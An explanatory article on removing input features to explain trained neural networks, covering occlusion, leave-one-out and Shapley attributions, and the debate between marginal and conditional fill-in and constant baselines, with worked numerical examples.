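# Removing input features from a trained neural network: why the result is ill-posed and what can be done

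## Why a trained network cannot be run without one of its inputs

Feature removal is a family of techniques for explaining a machine-learning model's output. An investigator removes part of the input, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. A feature is one input variable, such as a patient's age, or a group of variables treated as one, such as the pixels in an image patch. If a predicted stroke risk falls sharply when age is removed, age presumably influenced the prediction, and the size of the fall can serve as age's attribution, a score for how much it influenced the output. In occlusion, the best-known version for images, the investigator covers a region of the picture and measures the change in the score for a label such as "dog" or "tumour".

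A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples, and after that the weights normally stay fixed. The number of values the function takes, called its input dimension, normally stays fixed too, so a network trained on three measurements per patient cannot compute an output from only two.

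### The arithmetic of a missing input

The first layer of a typical network computes z = Wx + b. Here x is the list of input values, W is a table (matrix) of weights with one column per input, and b is a list of constants. With three inputs and two outputs this comes to

z₁ = w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ + w₁₃x₃ + b₁

z₂ = w₂₁x₁ + w₂₂x₂ + w₂₃x₃ + b₂

Suppose x₁ is missing. The list x now has length two but W still has three columns, so they can't be multiplied. Deleting the first column of W makes multiplication possible again and removes the terms w₁₁x₁ and w₂₁x₁ from the sums. Setting x₁ to zero removes the same terms. For each patient, both methods give the same z and therefore the same results in all later layers, so deleting the column is equivalent to substituting zero for the missing value.

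Deleting an input has the same effect as setting it to zero, and what zero means depends on how the data were recorded. Suppose a first-layer unit computes 0.05 × age + 0.02 × systolic blood pressure + 0.3 × smoker − 5. For a 60-year-old smoker with a pressure of 150, it gives 3 + 3 + 0.3 − 5 = 1.3. Deleting age gives −1.7, the value for the same patient at age 0. If age had instead been recorded as years above 50, the same function would have a constant of −2.5 in place of −5. The patient's age would be recorded as 10 and the unit would still give 1.3, but deleting age would now give 0.8, because zero stands for age 50. The two versions of the unit therefore give the same output for every patient when age is included, but different outputs when it is deleted.

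A newborn smoker is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those in the training data. Such inputs are easy to produce when features are correlated, that is, when the value of one carries information about another (strictly, correlation is linear, but writers on this subject often use the word for any dependence). In a hospital's records, an age of zero may be unremarkable and a blood pressure of 150 certainly is, but the two hardly ever occur together because blood pressure tends to rise with age.

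The ordinary layer above needs a fixed number of inputs. *Haphazard Inputs as Images in Online Learning* (2025), a paper on data streams whose features come and go, says this of existing deep-learning architectures in general, which is somewhat too strong because some networks accept shorter inputs. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) points out that a person can ignore part of a picture, whereas a convolutional network, a common type of image model, needs a contiguous image, so any region removed from the picture must still be filled with some pixel values.

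### Why investigators remove features all the same

Inspecting a network's weights is of limited help in working out how age affects a prediction, because the influence of age runs through thousands or millions of weights, with nonlinear steps between the layers, and can depend on the values of all the other features. The gradient, which is the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in an input, is a good measure of the effect of changing age from 60 to 60.01. But it can be close to zero for patients whose age has already pushed the predicted risk to its ceiling, even though age mattered most for them.

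Comparing the output with and without the feature is the more direct test. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which one finds two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one and attributes the difference in outcome to that circumstance. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) notes that most attribution methods depend on measuring the effect of removing a feature.

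Mill's method requires the two cases to differ only in the factor being tested, but replacing an input with a substitute value introduces a second difference. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe an image classifier that correctly labelled a brain scan as showing a tumour. When they blacked out patches that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, the label changed to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. Attributions computed from that classifier would wrongly treat the blacked-out patches as having contained evidence of a tumour.

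### The value of an incomplete input

Let f be the trained model, x the input to explain, and N the set of all d features. For any subset S of N, let v(S) be the output when only the features in S are available. The network does not supply this output when S omits any feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026) call v a value function in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

Covert and colleagues require two things of such a function. First, it must agree with the model when every feature is present, so v(N) = f(x). Second, v(S) must not change when the features outside S change, since otherwise information leaks from features that are supposed to be absent. Blurring part of a photograph violates the second requirement, because a blurred mountain is still recognisable. Together, the two requirements still leave nearly everything about v open. Twenty features have 1,048,576 subsets, and the value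 of v is determined by f for only one of them, the full set.

Once v is in place, the simplest attribution is leave-one-out importance, the drop in output when a single feature goes:

φᵢ = v(N) − v(N \ {i})

Removing one feature at a time takes only one extra run of the model per feature when the substitute is a single value, but it is known to miss the importance of features that carry overlapping information. For example, suppose a model outputs 10 if either of two laboratory tests is positive and 0 if neither is. If a patient tests positive on both, and a test is removed by entering it as negative, removing either one alone leaves the output at 10. Both tests therefore get an importance of zero, even though the prediction depends only on them. Covert and colleagues warn of the same effect in groups of correlated features, which can matter a great deal together but score near zero individually.

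The Shapley value deals with this by averaging. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 for cooperative games, as a way of dividing a joint payoff among players, and in attribution the features take the players' part. Start from no features, add them one at a time in some order, and note how much v changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

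φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The laboratory example has two orders. In both, the first test adds 10 and the second adds nothing, so each test's average is 5.

The two fives add up to the full 10. In general, Shapley values sum to v(N) − v(∅), the output with all features minus the output with none. They are also equal for interchangeable features and zero for a feature that never changes v, and when two games are added together, their Shapley values add too. The Shapley value is the only division of the output with all these properties, which explains much of its popularity. But it is unique only for a given v, and v depends on how we define a feature's absence, so a different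 definition can give different Shapley values.

The Shapley value also depends far more on the choice of substitute than leave-one-out does. Leave-one-out uses inputs with one feature missing. The Shapley formula gives equal total weight to subsets of every size from 0 to d − 1, so its inputs are missing about half the features on average. If the input is an image, most of it can be substitute values.

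### Three choices behind 26 methods

Covert and colleagues found that 26 existing explanation methods, from computer vision, statistics and game theory, all work by simulating the removal of features, and that three choices specify each method. The first is the removal rule, which sets what the model receives in place of an absent feature. The second is the behaviour the investigator tracks, such as a single prediction or the model's loss (its error) over a whole dataset. The third is the summary, which turns the values for many subsets of features into something a person can read, such as leave-one-out scores or Shapley values.

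In the table below, marginal fill-in means drawing the missing value from the feature's overall distribution, ignoring the remaining features. Conditional fill-in means drawing it from the feature's distribution given the values of the remaining features. With both rules, the investigator averages the network's output over the draws.

| Method | Removal rule | Behaviour explained | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
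| Occlusion | Set to zero | One prediction | Leave-one-out |
| PredDiff | Conditional fill-in, approximated | One prediction | Leave-one-out |
| LIME, for images | Set to a default, such as grey | One prediction | Coefficients of a simple additive model fitted to many altered copies |
| KernelSHAP | Marginal fill-in | One prediction | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | Marginal fill-in | Loss over a dataset | Leave-one-out |
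| Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) | Train a separate model without the feature | Loss over a dataset | Leave-one-out |

Under this scheme, some methods with different names are closely related. Occlusion and PredDiff, for example, differ only in the removal rule. Any removal rule can be combined with any behaviour and any summary, and Covert and colleagues used such combinations to build and compare more than 60 new methods. The scheme also helps prevent comparisons between scores that measure different things. Occlusion and LOCO both leave out one feature at a time, but *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) stresses that occlusion describes a single trained model, while LOCO measures how useful a feature is for training a model of that type. A feature can score high on occlusion and low on LOCO, as one would expect if the existing model relies heavily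 on it but a new model could use a correlated feature instead.

The choices are independent, but the removal rule is the hardest to justify. Whether to track a single prediction or the average loss depends on what the investigator wants to know, and both can be calculated from the model's outputs on complete inputs. The removal rule has to define outputs for incomplete inputs, which the model does not provide. Sarpong and Commey judge that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution, and they trace much of the disagreement between explanations to the ambiguity in defining it.

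### What "ill-posed" means for v(S)

Sarpong and Commey also write that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is "usually ill-posed". They use the term informally, but it has an exact meaning in mathematics. In 1902 Jacques Hadamard set out conditions that a problem should meet before anyone tries to solve it, and the lecture notes *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (2025) state them in modern form. A solution must exist for every possible set of data, it must be unique, and it must be stable, meaning that it changes continuously with the data. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. The notes give differentiation as an example of instability, because adding a ripple too small to see to a smooth curve can change its slope greatly if the ripple is fast enough.

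Hadamard had the equations of physics in mind, so his conditions have to be adapted to feature removal. *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* (2026) makes a similar adaptation in statistics, applying them to fitting models to data. For feature removal, we are given a trained model f and an input x, and the unknown is v(S).

For a solution to exist, f and x must determine a value of v(S) for every subset S of the features. They determine one only for S = N, the full set, because f accepts only complete inputs. Any removal rule fixes this by completing the input.

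The value v(S) is not unique given f and x, because every possible baseline (a constant used as the substitute) yields a value function that meets both of Covert and colleagues' demands. For the first-layer unit above, a baseline age of zero gives age a leave-one-out importance of 1.3 − (−1.7) = 3.0, while a baseline age of 50 gives 1.3 − 0.8 = 0.5. The model does not determine which is right. Averaging over many substitutes still requires a choice, since marginal and conditional fill-in generally give different results when features are correlated, and researchers dispute which to use. The problem is like a system of equations with fewer independent equations than unknowns, where infinitely many solutions fit the same data.

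Stability requires that small changes in what is given produce only small changes in v(S). If the network and the baseline are fixed, this usually holds in the strict sense, because most networks are continuous functions of their inputs. The output may still change greatly over a short distance, which is called ill-conditioning. The problem is worse if only the training data are given and the network can vary, as it does when someone retrains it. Suppose two features are always equal in the data. The functions x₁, x₂ and 101x₁ − 100x₂ then agree on every training example. For a patient with x₁ = x₂ = 1, all three output 1. Replacing the second feature with zero gives outputs of 1, 0 and 101.

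Real features are rarely exact copies of each other, but near-copies are common. When x₁ and x₂ are near-copies, using one instead of the other barely changes the training error, so noise in the data or chance in training can determine which one the network uses. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) describes the same weakness in classifiers. The data largely determine the boundary between two classes in regions that contain data, but elsewhere the boundary is somewhat arbitrary and may depend on the random initial weights. Replacing a feature with zero can move an input into a region without data.

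Researchers usually treat an ill-posed problem by adding an assumption strong enough to single out one answer, and a removal rule is such an assumption. Choosing a rule guarantees that an answer exists and is unique, but the investigator still has to test whether it is stable. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they ask authors to report theirs alongside the scores. Reporting the rule lets readers reproduce the scores, but defending it requires explaining what the feature's absence was supposed to mean.

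## Deciding what absence should mean when features are correlated

Suppose we want to remove age from the record of a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 150. Marginal fill-in replaces the patient's age with the ages of randomly chosen patients. Conditional fill-in replaces it only with ages that are plausible for someone with that blood pressure, most of them fairly high. Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about which of these counts as removing a feature.

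### What the training data leave open

One might hope to settle the matter by looking at what the model learned from its data. But when two features are always equal, such as one temperature stored in two columns, the data cannot distinguish between the functions x₁, x₂ and 101x₁ − 100x₂ from the previous section. These belong to an infinite family:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose a network computes x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂), and the two features are equal in every training example. The output on those examples is x₁, so the training error is the same for every value of c. At the input (2, 2), the output is 2 whatever c is, but setting x₂ to zero changes it to 2 + 2c, which can be any number. More data of the same kind would not determine c, because x₁ and x₂ would be equal in the new examples too. Some training methods are biased toward small weights, which favours c = −½, the average of the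 two features, but the data provide no evidence for that value.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, give the general form of this argument. The data manifold is the region of the input space that the data occupy. If the data have n features but vary in only d independent directions, then n − d independent expressions equal zero throughout the manifold, like x₁ − x₂ above. Adding a multiple of any of these expressions to any of the model's n inputs leaves its outputs on the data unchanged. With ten features and three independent directions, this gives a 70-dimensional family of functions with identical outputs on the data.

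### A worked example with a correlation of 0.9

Exact duplicates are an extreme case, so take two features that each follow a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1) and have a correlation of 0.9. Their joint density, which measures how probable the neighbourhood of a point is, is proportional to

exp[ −(x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.38 ]

At (2, 2) the exponent is −0.8/0.38 = −2.1, and at (2, 0) it is −4/0.38 = −10.5. The point (2, 0) is therefore about 4,500 times less probable than (2, 2), even though 0 is the most common value of x₂ on its own. If the features were independent, (2, 0) would be about seven times more probable than (2, 2).

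Among people with x₁ = 2, x₂ averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.44, and only about 1 in 55,000 has an x₂ of 0 or below. When marginal fill-in replaces x₂ for such a person, half the values it draws are 0 or below.

The model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ ignores x₂ and outputs 2 at the point (2, 2). Explaining this output with Shapley values requires v(S) for all four subsets of the features.

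| Available features | v(S), marginal fill-in | v(S), conditional fill-in |
|---|---|---|
| None | Average of x₁ = 0 | Average of x₁ = 0 |
| x₁ only | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ only | Average of x₁ = 0 | Average of x₁ among people with x₂ = 2, which is 1.8 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The two columns differ in a single entry. Each Shapley value averages what a feature adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. With marginal fill-in:

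φ₁ = ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 2

φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0

With conditional fill-in:

φ₁ = ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 1.8) = 1.1

φ₂ = ½(1.8 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0.9

Both pairs add up to 2, and both value functions meet the two requirements of Covert and colleagues, so we can't use these criteria to choose between them. Conditional fill-in gives x₂ almost half the credit even though the model ignores it, because knowing x₂ is nearly as good as knowing x₁.

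### The case for marginal fill-in

The dispute grew out of SHAP, a popular software package for computing Shapley values that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. Their theory defined v(S) by conditional fill-in, but their KernelSHAP algorithm drew values from the marginal distribution. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) distinguishes two motives for using the marginal distribution. Lundberg and Lee used it as an approximation to save computation. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues on causal grounds that the marginal version is the right quantity, and that work on better conditional estimates was taking SHAP in the wrong direction.

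Their argument treats a model's inputs as causes of its output. In the theory of causality that Judea Pearl developed, observing that a variable has some value is different from setting it to that value, which he writes with the operator "do". To find the effect of setting x₂ to 2, we overwrite the x₂ field with 2 in every record, leave x₁ as it was, and average the outputs. In symbols,

E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

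where Y is the model's output, E stands for an average, and X_rest, the remaining features, keep their ordinary joint distribution. The right-hand side is marginal fill-in. In the worked example it gives 0, since overwriting x₂ does nothing to a model that outputs x₁. Conditional fill-in instead picks out the people whose x₂ is already 2. Their outputs average 1.8, but only because their x₁ is high, and so x₂ gets credit for an effect of x₁.

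Janzing and colleagues also tested both rules on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone motion data. They defined a feature's true attribution as its weight times its distance from the average, and marginal fill-in came closer to it. This definition makes the test circular, so the experiment adds little to the argument. For a linear model, marginal fill-in yields exactly that product, apart from sampling error.

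Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reach a similar position from axioms. Their Dummy axiom requires an attribution of zero for any feature that can't change the model's output, whatever values the other features take. Shapley values guarantee a zero only for features that never change v. Under conditional fill-in, a feature can change v without changing f, as x₂ does in the table above when it raises v from 0 to 1.8.

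In their more extreme example, a model outputs y² and ignores a second feature, x. Nearly all the data lie at (1, 1) and (1, 2), so the average output is about 2.5. In a rare case, x and y are both 5 and the output is 25. Either value alone identifies the rare case, so conditional fill-in splits the difference of 22.5 equally between the features and gives x an attribution of 11.25. The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model of disease progression to the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of ten features, but conditional fill-in gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. They warn that in a fairness audit, such scores could lead someone to believe that a model uses a feature that its designers had successfully kept from it.

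"The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation" criticizes conditional averages partly on grounds of estimation. It computes them from the training records that match the patient on the available features. If each of the patient's values occurs only once in the data, the only match is the patient's own record, and every feature gets the same attribution. This is a serious practical problem with continuous measurements, but it is an objection to this way of estimating the conditional distribution, not to defining absence by it. The paper's own proposal, Baseline Shapley, replaces each absent feature with a constant, and averaging it over baselines drawn from the data gives marginal fill-in. The paper acknowledges that Baseline Shapley tends to build unrealistic inputs, such as photographs mixed with black pixels.

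### The case for conditional fill-in

Frye and colleagues consider those unrealistic inputs the decisive objection. We can return to the functions x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂), whose two features are always equal and average zero, and explain their output of 2 at (2, 2).

| c | Function | φ₁ and φ₂, marginal | φ₁ and φ₂, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₁ | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| −½ | ½x₁ + ½x₂ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
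| −1 | x₂ | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 100 | 101x₁ − 100x₂ | 202 and −200 | 1 and 1 |

For any given patient, all four functions make the same prediction. Conditional fill-in gives them all the same explanation because it never runs the model on an input where x₁ and x₂ differ. Marginal fill-in gives four different explanations, based on how the functions behave on inputs that no patient will ever have.

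Marginal fill-in can conceal a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. If the other features determine a person's sex, one can replace sex in the model's formula with an expression in those features. The new function has no input for sex but makes the same predictions, and marginal fill-in gives sex an attribution of zero. Frye and colleagues did this approximately with census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data. Its marginal attribution for sex, averaged over the dataset, was zero, whereas conditional fill-in gave similar explanations for both networks.

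The two fairness arguments support opposite choices, but both describe real errors. An auditor who uses marginal fill-in can clear a model that reconstructs sex from other fields. With conditional fill-in, the auditor can accuse a model of using sex when it only uses something correlated with sex, such as a job requirement that more men than women meet. A conditional score shows that knowing a person's sex helps predict the model's output, but an auditor can't tell from either score whether that is unfair.

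Frye and colleagues also argue that marginal fill-in doesn't even show how the formula works, because a complex network may do almost anything on inputs unlike its training data. To test this, they generated 10,000 points with 20 features. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. They trained an outlier detector, which classified every point correctly. Since an outlier's first five features break the usual pattern, those five should get the highest attributions. Marginal fill-in failed to rank them highest in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two-thirds at the highest. Conditional fill-in failed far less often. Marginal fill-in mixes features from different points, which also breaks the pattern, so it was creating outliers itself. This example suits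 conditional fill-in unusually well, since the detector's whole task was to detect broken correlations.

Covert and colleagues argue from probability theory instead. A classifier's output estimates the probability of a label given all the features. Suppose that v(S) should likewise estimate the probability of the label given only the features in S. The laws of probability then leave no choice:

v(S) = Σ f(x_S, x′) × p(x′ | x_S)

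The sum runs over all possible values x′ of the missing features, and p(x′ | x_S) is the probability of those values given the features that remain. This is conditional fill-in, and Covert and colleagues prove that it is the only rule consistent with both the model and the distribution of the data. An analogous result holds for models that predict a quantity. In the worked example, conditional fill-in gives 1.8, which is the average output for people with x₂ = 2. Marginal fill-in gives 0, which would be correct in a population where x₂ carried no information about x₁. A constant baseline is consistent with a population in which everyone has the baseline values.

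The proof is sound, but it depends on interpreting v(S) as a prediction from partial information. Janzing and colleagues interpret it as the result of setting some inputs, in which case it need not match the average output for people with x₂ = 2. Covert and colleagues concede that conditional fill-in can make unused features look important, and that an interventional rule may be preferable for someone who wants to know how the model calculates its predictions.

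Under the information reading, the explanation of a perfect model describes the data. If a model's outputs equal the true probabilities, conditional fill-in makes v(S) the true probability of the label given S, so any other perfect model would have the same explanation. Frye and colleagues checked this on a drug-use survey, using a model that predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional attributions of the single original model. This agreement is more reassuring for a scientist who wants to learn about drug use than for an engineer who wants to know what is peculiar to this model.

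### Defects of both rules

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice a catch-22. Its example against marginal fill-in is a model with three inputs, the third of which is the product of the first two. Replacing the third while keeping the others almost always produces a record in which it no longer equals that product. The explanation then depends on the model's outputs outside the range of its training data. The paper cites simulations by Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch in which this extrapolation made importance scores highly misleading.

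Their main objection to conditional fill-in, apart from having to estimate a distribution for every subset of features, is that the scores depend on which columns the investigator includes. Suppose someone adds a third column to the worked example, an exact copy of x₂, which the model also ignores. In a third of the possible orders, x₁ comes first and adds 2. In the rest, it follows at least one copy of x₂ and adds only 0.2. Its attribution falls from 1.1 to ⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × 0.2 = 0.8, and each copy of x₂ gets 0.6. With nine identical x₂ columns in total, x₁ would get 0.38, although it is still the only feature in the formula. Marginal fill-in would give it 2 in every case.

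The effect also appears with ordinary correlated features. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to a health survey of 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they included body mass index as a fifth feature in the conditional attributions, it received credit even though the model did not use it, and the other features lost some credit.

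*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise. It weakens the Dummy axiom, so that a feature must get zero attribution only if changing it affects neither the model's output nor the probability density of the data. The attributions add up to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′), where p is the density and x′ is a baseline. Outputs at implausible inputs therefore count for little. The drawback is that the scores explain the output multiplied by a density, which is probably not what most users want explained.

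### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the investigator's purpose. They recommend marginal fill-in, which is "true to the model", for explaining a particular model, and conditional fill-in, which is "true to the data", for learning about the world through a model.

Their first case is a bank that refuses someone a loan. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, an online lender, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and reset up to ten of them, one after another, to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. But the test favours that ranking by construction, because their model is linear in the log odds of default, and for a linear model the marginal attribution is the change that results from resetting a feature to its average. *Explaining the Model and Feature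 Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) shows that which ranking does best depends on the values to which features are reset. It splits the conditional Shapley value into a part for the model's direct response and a part for dependence among features. On a linear model of house prices, marginal Shapley values gave the best ranking when the test reset features to their overall averages, but the direct-response part did better when the test used their averages given the other features.

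The other case is a search for genes that affect a cancer drug. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, so they knew the right answer. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression whose penalty on weights sets many of them to zero. A Lasso tends to keep only one or two genes from a correlated group, and not necessarily the ones that matter. Conditional attributions spread credit to the genes the Lasso dropped, and ranking genes by them recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal attributions. Chen and colleagues also found that one can instead fit an elastic net, whose penalty tends to spread weight across correlated features, so that marginal attributions spread the credit too.

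Spreading credit among correlated features can also reward features that have no direct effect on the outcome. *MinShap* (2026) considers a chain in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and only X₃ influences the outcome directly. Once X₃ is known, the other two add no information, yet they can still get positive Shapley values. A biologist could use such a ranking to choose which genes to test next, but should not read it as a list of causes.

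The advice to choose by purpose has spread, and *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) repeats it almost unchanged, but the disagreement continues. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional form as having "become standard" and leaves the marginal form aside, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy". The advice is sensible, but "true to the model" can mean describing the formula on all possible inputs or describing what the model does with the inputs it actually receives. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, the functions x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂) differ as formulas but give the same output on every input the model receives.

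### Whether an intervention can justify an impossible input

Janzing and colleagues answer the objection that marginal fill-in creates impossible inputs by distinguishing a person's true features from the values entered into the program. Even if x₁ and x₂ are equal in every patient, a clerk can type x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, and the program will return an output. The intervention changes only the entered values. Marginal fill-in is therefore well defined, and its result is a fact about the program.

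The reply works only if one can set the inputs separately. In the earlier model, the third input is the product of the first two. If a separate database supplies the product, someone could overwrite it alone. If the software computes it from x₁ and x₂, it is an intermediate step and not an input, and the natural intervention is to change x₁ or x₂ and let the product follow. The function f is the same in both cases. Janzing and colleagues say the only causal knowledge they need is that the inputs cause the output, but one also has to know which inputs a user can change independently.

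The effect of changing a feature in the model's input also does not predict the effect of changing it in the world. If a patient stops smoking, their blood pressure may fall too, but overwriting the smoking field leaves the recorded blood pressure unchanged. The same problem arises for the refused loan applicant, because paying off a debt can change several entries on the form at once. Advising such people requires knowing how the features affect one another. Causal versions of the Shapley value use that knowledge, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) considers them less practical than either marginal or conditional fill-in, and Kumar and colleagues object that the results of these methods are sensitive to how much the investigator claims to know.

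Even when someone can set the inputs separately, the result may be of little interest. For the function with c = 100, overwriting x₂ with zero changes the output from 2 to 202. An engineer needs to know this if the two columns come from separate sensors and one of them may fail and report zero. But a doctor who asks why a patient received a score of 2 learns nothing from it, because the score would have been 2 for any value of c. The interventional reading justifies marginal fill-in as a description of the program, including its behaviour on impossible inputs, but it gives no reason to think that this behaviour explains a prediction for a real input.

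## Replacing a feature with a constant value

Unlike marginal and conditional fill-in, a constant baseline needs only one run of the network for each set of removed features and no estimate of how the features are distributed. The result is also easy to state, as the network's output when age is zero or part of a photograph is grey. However, it is hard to justify treating zero or grey as the absence of a feature.

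### Occlusion with a sliding grey square

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, asked whether an image classifier recognises the object in a photograph or relies on its surroundings. They had trained a convolutional network on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Their test, with the scanning path that *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes, goes as follows:

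1. Run the network on the whole image and record the probability of the correct label.
2. Cover the top left corner with a grey square, run the network again and record the new probability.
3. Move the square to the right by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and repeat. At the end of the row, move down and start again from the left.
4. Colour each position according to the probability recorded there.

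In the heat map, low values mark the important regions. Newcomers can easily read it backwards, and *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) stresses that each colour shows the result with that region hidden. Subtracting each value from the original probability gives leave-one-out attributions.

Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the most probable label at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the label stayed "Pomeranian" at most positions of the square, but changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and not the ball. In a picture of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel, even though lettering on the car produced the strongest response in the network's fifth layer. They concluded that the network was locating the objects. They illustrated this with only three photographs, but the change to "tennis ball"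 is good evidence that the network was still using the pixels that remained.

The description of the test doesn't give the size of the square or the stride, so anyone who repeats it must choose both. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, the network's input size, a 32-pixel square with a stride of 16 takes 13 positions in each of 13 rows, or 169 runs. A stride of one pixel would require 37,249 runs. The output may hardly change if the square is so small that the surrounding pixels reveal what it hides. If the square is too large, it may cover several objects at once, and the map can't show which of them mattered.

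Zeiler and Fergus don't explain the choice of grey either, but their preprocessing suggests a reason. They subtracted each pixel's average over all the training images, so the network received values from about −128 to 128 instead of 0 to 255. The average image is close to a uniform grey, so a grey square becomes values near zero, while a black square becomes values around −100 or lower. Black and zero are therefore different substitutes for this network, and an investigator who reports setting pixels to zero should say whether this was before or after preprocessing.

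### The reasons offered for each substitute

The usual argument for replacing a feature with zero is that an input of zeros can produce an output of zero. If all the constants b in a network are zero and its nonlinear steps turn zero into zero, then an input of zeros produces zeros in every layer and an output of exactly zero for every class. According to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the output is often near zero even when the constants are nonzero, which makes zero a "reasonable, although arbitrary" choice. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* objects that this argument applies to an input consisting entirely of zeros and does not carry over to an image in which only one region is zero, as in the images that occlusion produces.

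For photographs, a more intuitive argument is that a black picture contains no objects. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, consider blacking out a pixel a more natural way to remove its information than giving it a random value. Their examples show that a black patch can be harmless. The Inception network labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, and when they blacked out the areas to the left of the camera and above it, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966. However, they also warn that altered images often look unnatural, and that a score may fall simply because the training data contained nothing like them. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) raises the same problem with all-black images, which are outliers for most trained networks.

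Researchers working with tabular data often replace a feature with its average. If we know nothing about a patient's age, the average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. For linear models, substituting the average gives the same output as marginal fill-in, but for other models the results can differ widely. Suppose half the patients have x = 1, half have x = −1, and the model outputs x². The output is 1 for every patient, so marginal fill-in gives 1, but substituting the average, x = 0, gives 0. The average may also be a value that nobody has, such as 0.2 for a field that records smokers as 1 and everyone else as 0.

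A blurred copy of the image looks to a person like an image with its detail missing. Blurring changes edges and fine texture much more than smooth areas, so it biases the resulting scores toward edges and texture. It also reveals some of what it is meant to hide, as the mountain example in the first section showed. Random noise contains no trace of the original and doesn't bias the scores toward edges, but a photograph with a patch of static is hardly more natural than one with a black patch.

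Models that process text need different substitutes. They split a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. One possible substitute is an embedding of all zeros, which no word has. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) recommends it because the model's score is close to zero when all the embeddings are zero. Sundararajan and colleagues had tested this on a model that predicts the next word of a text. In 20 passages, they gradually scaled the embeddings of the ten preceding words down to zero, and the predicted word's score ended near zero in all but one. In the exception, the model was predicting the marker for words outside its vocabulary. The test shows that an input of only zero embeddings is neutral for that model, but it does not show that a single zero embedding is neutral within an ordinary sentence.

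The other common choice for text is a mask token. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was trained to predict words hidden by a special token. Unlike a grey square, the mask token therefore appears in the model's original training data. But people usually train BERT further before using it as a classifier, and the texts for this second stage normally contain no mask tokens. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give an extreme example. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge whether single words are positive or negative. Masking the only word always produces the same input, a lone mask token, and every explanation depends on the output for that input. Since the classifier's training data contain no examples of it, the output depends largely on the model's starting weights and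 training settings.

### How the choice of zero changes the score

As the first section showed, the effect of setting age to zero depends on which age is recorded as zero. If the function is f = 0.1 × age, the output for a patient aged 70 is 7. Setting age to zero changes the output to 0, so age gets an importance of 7.

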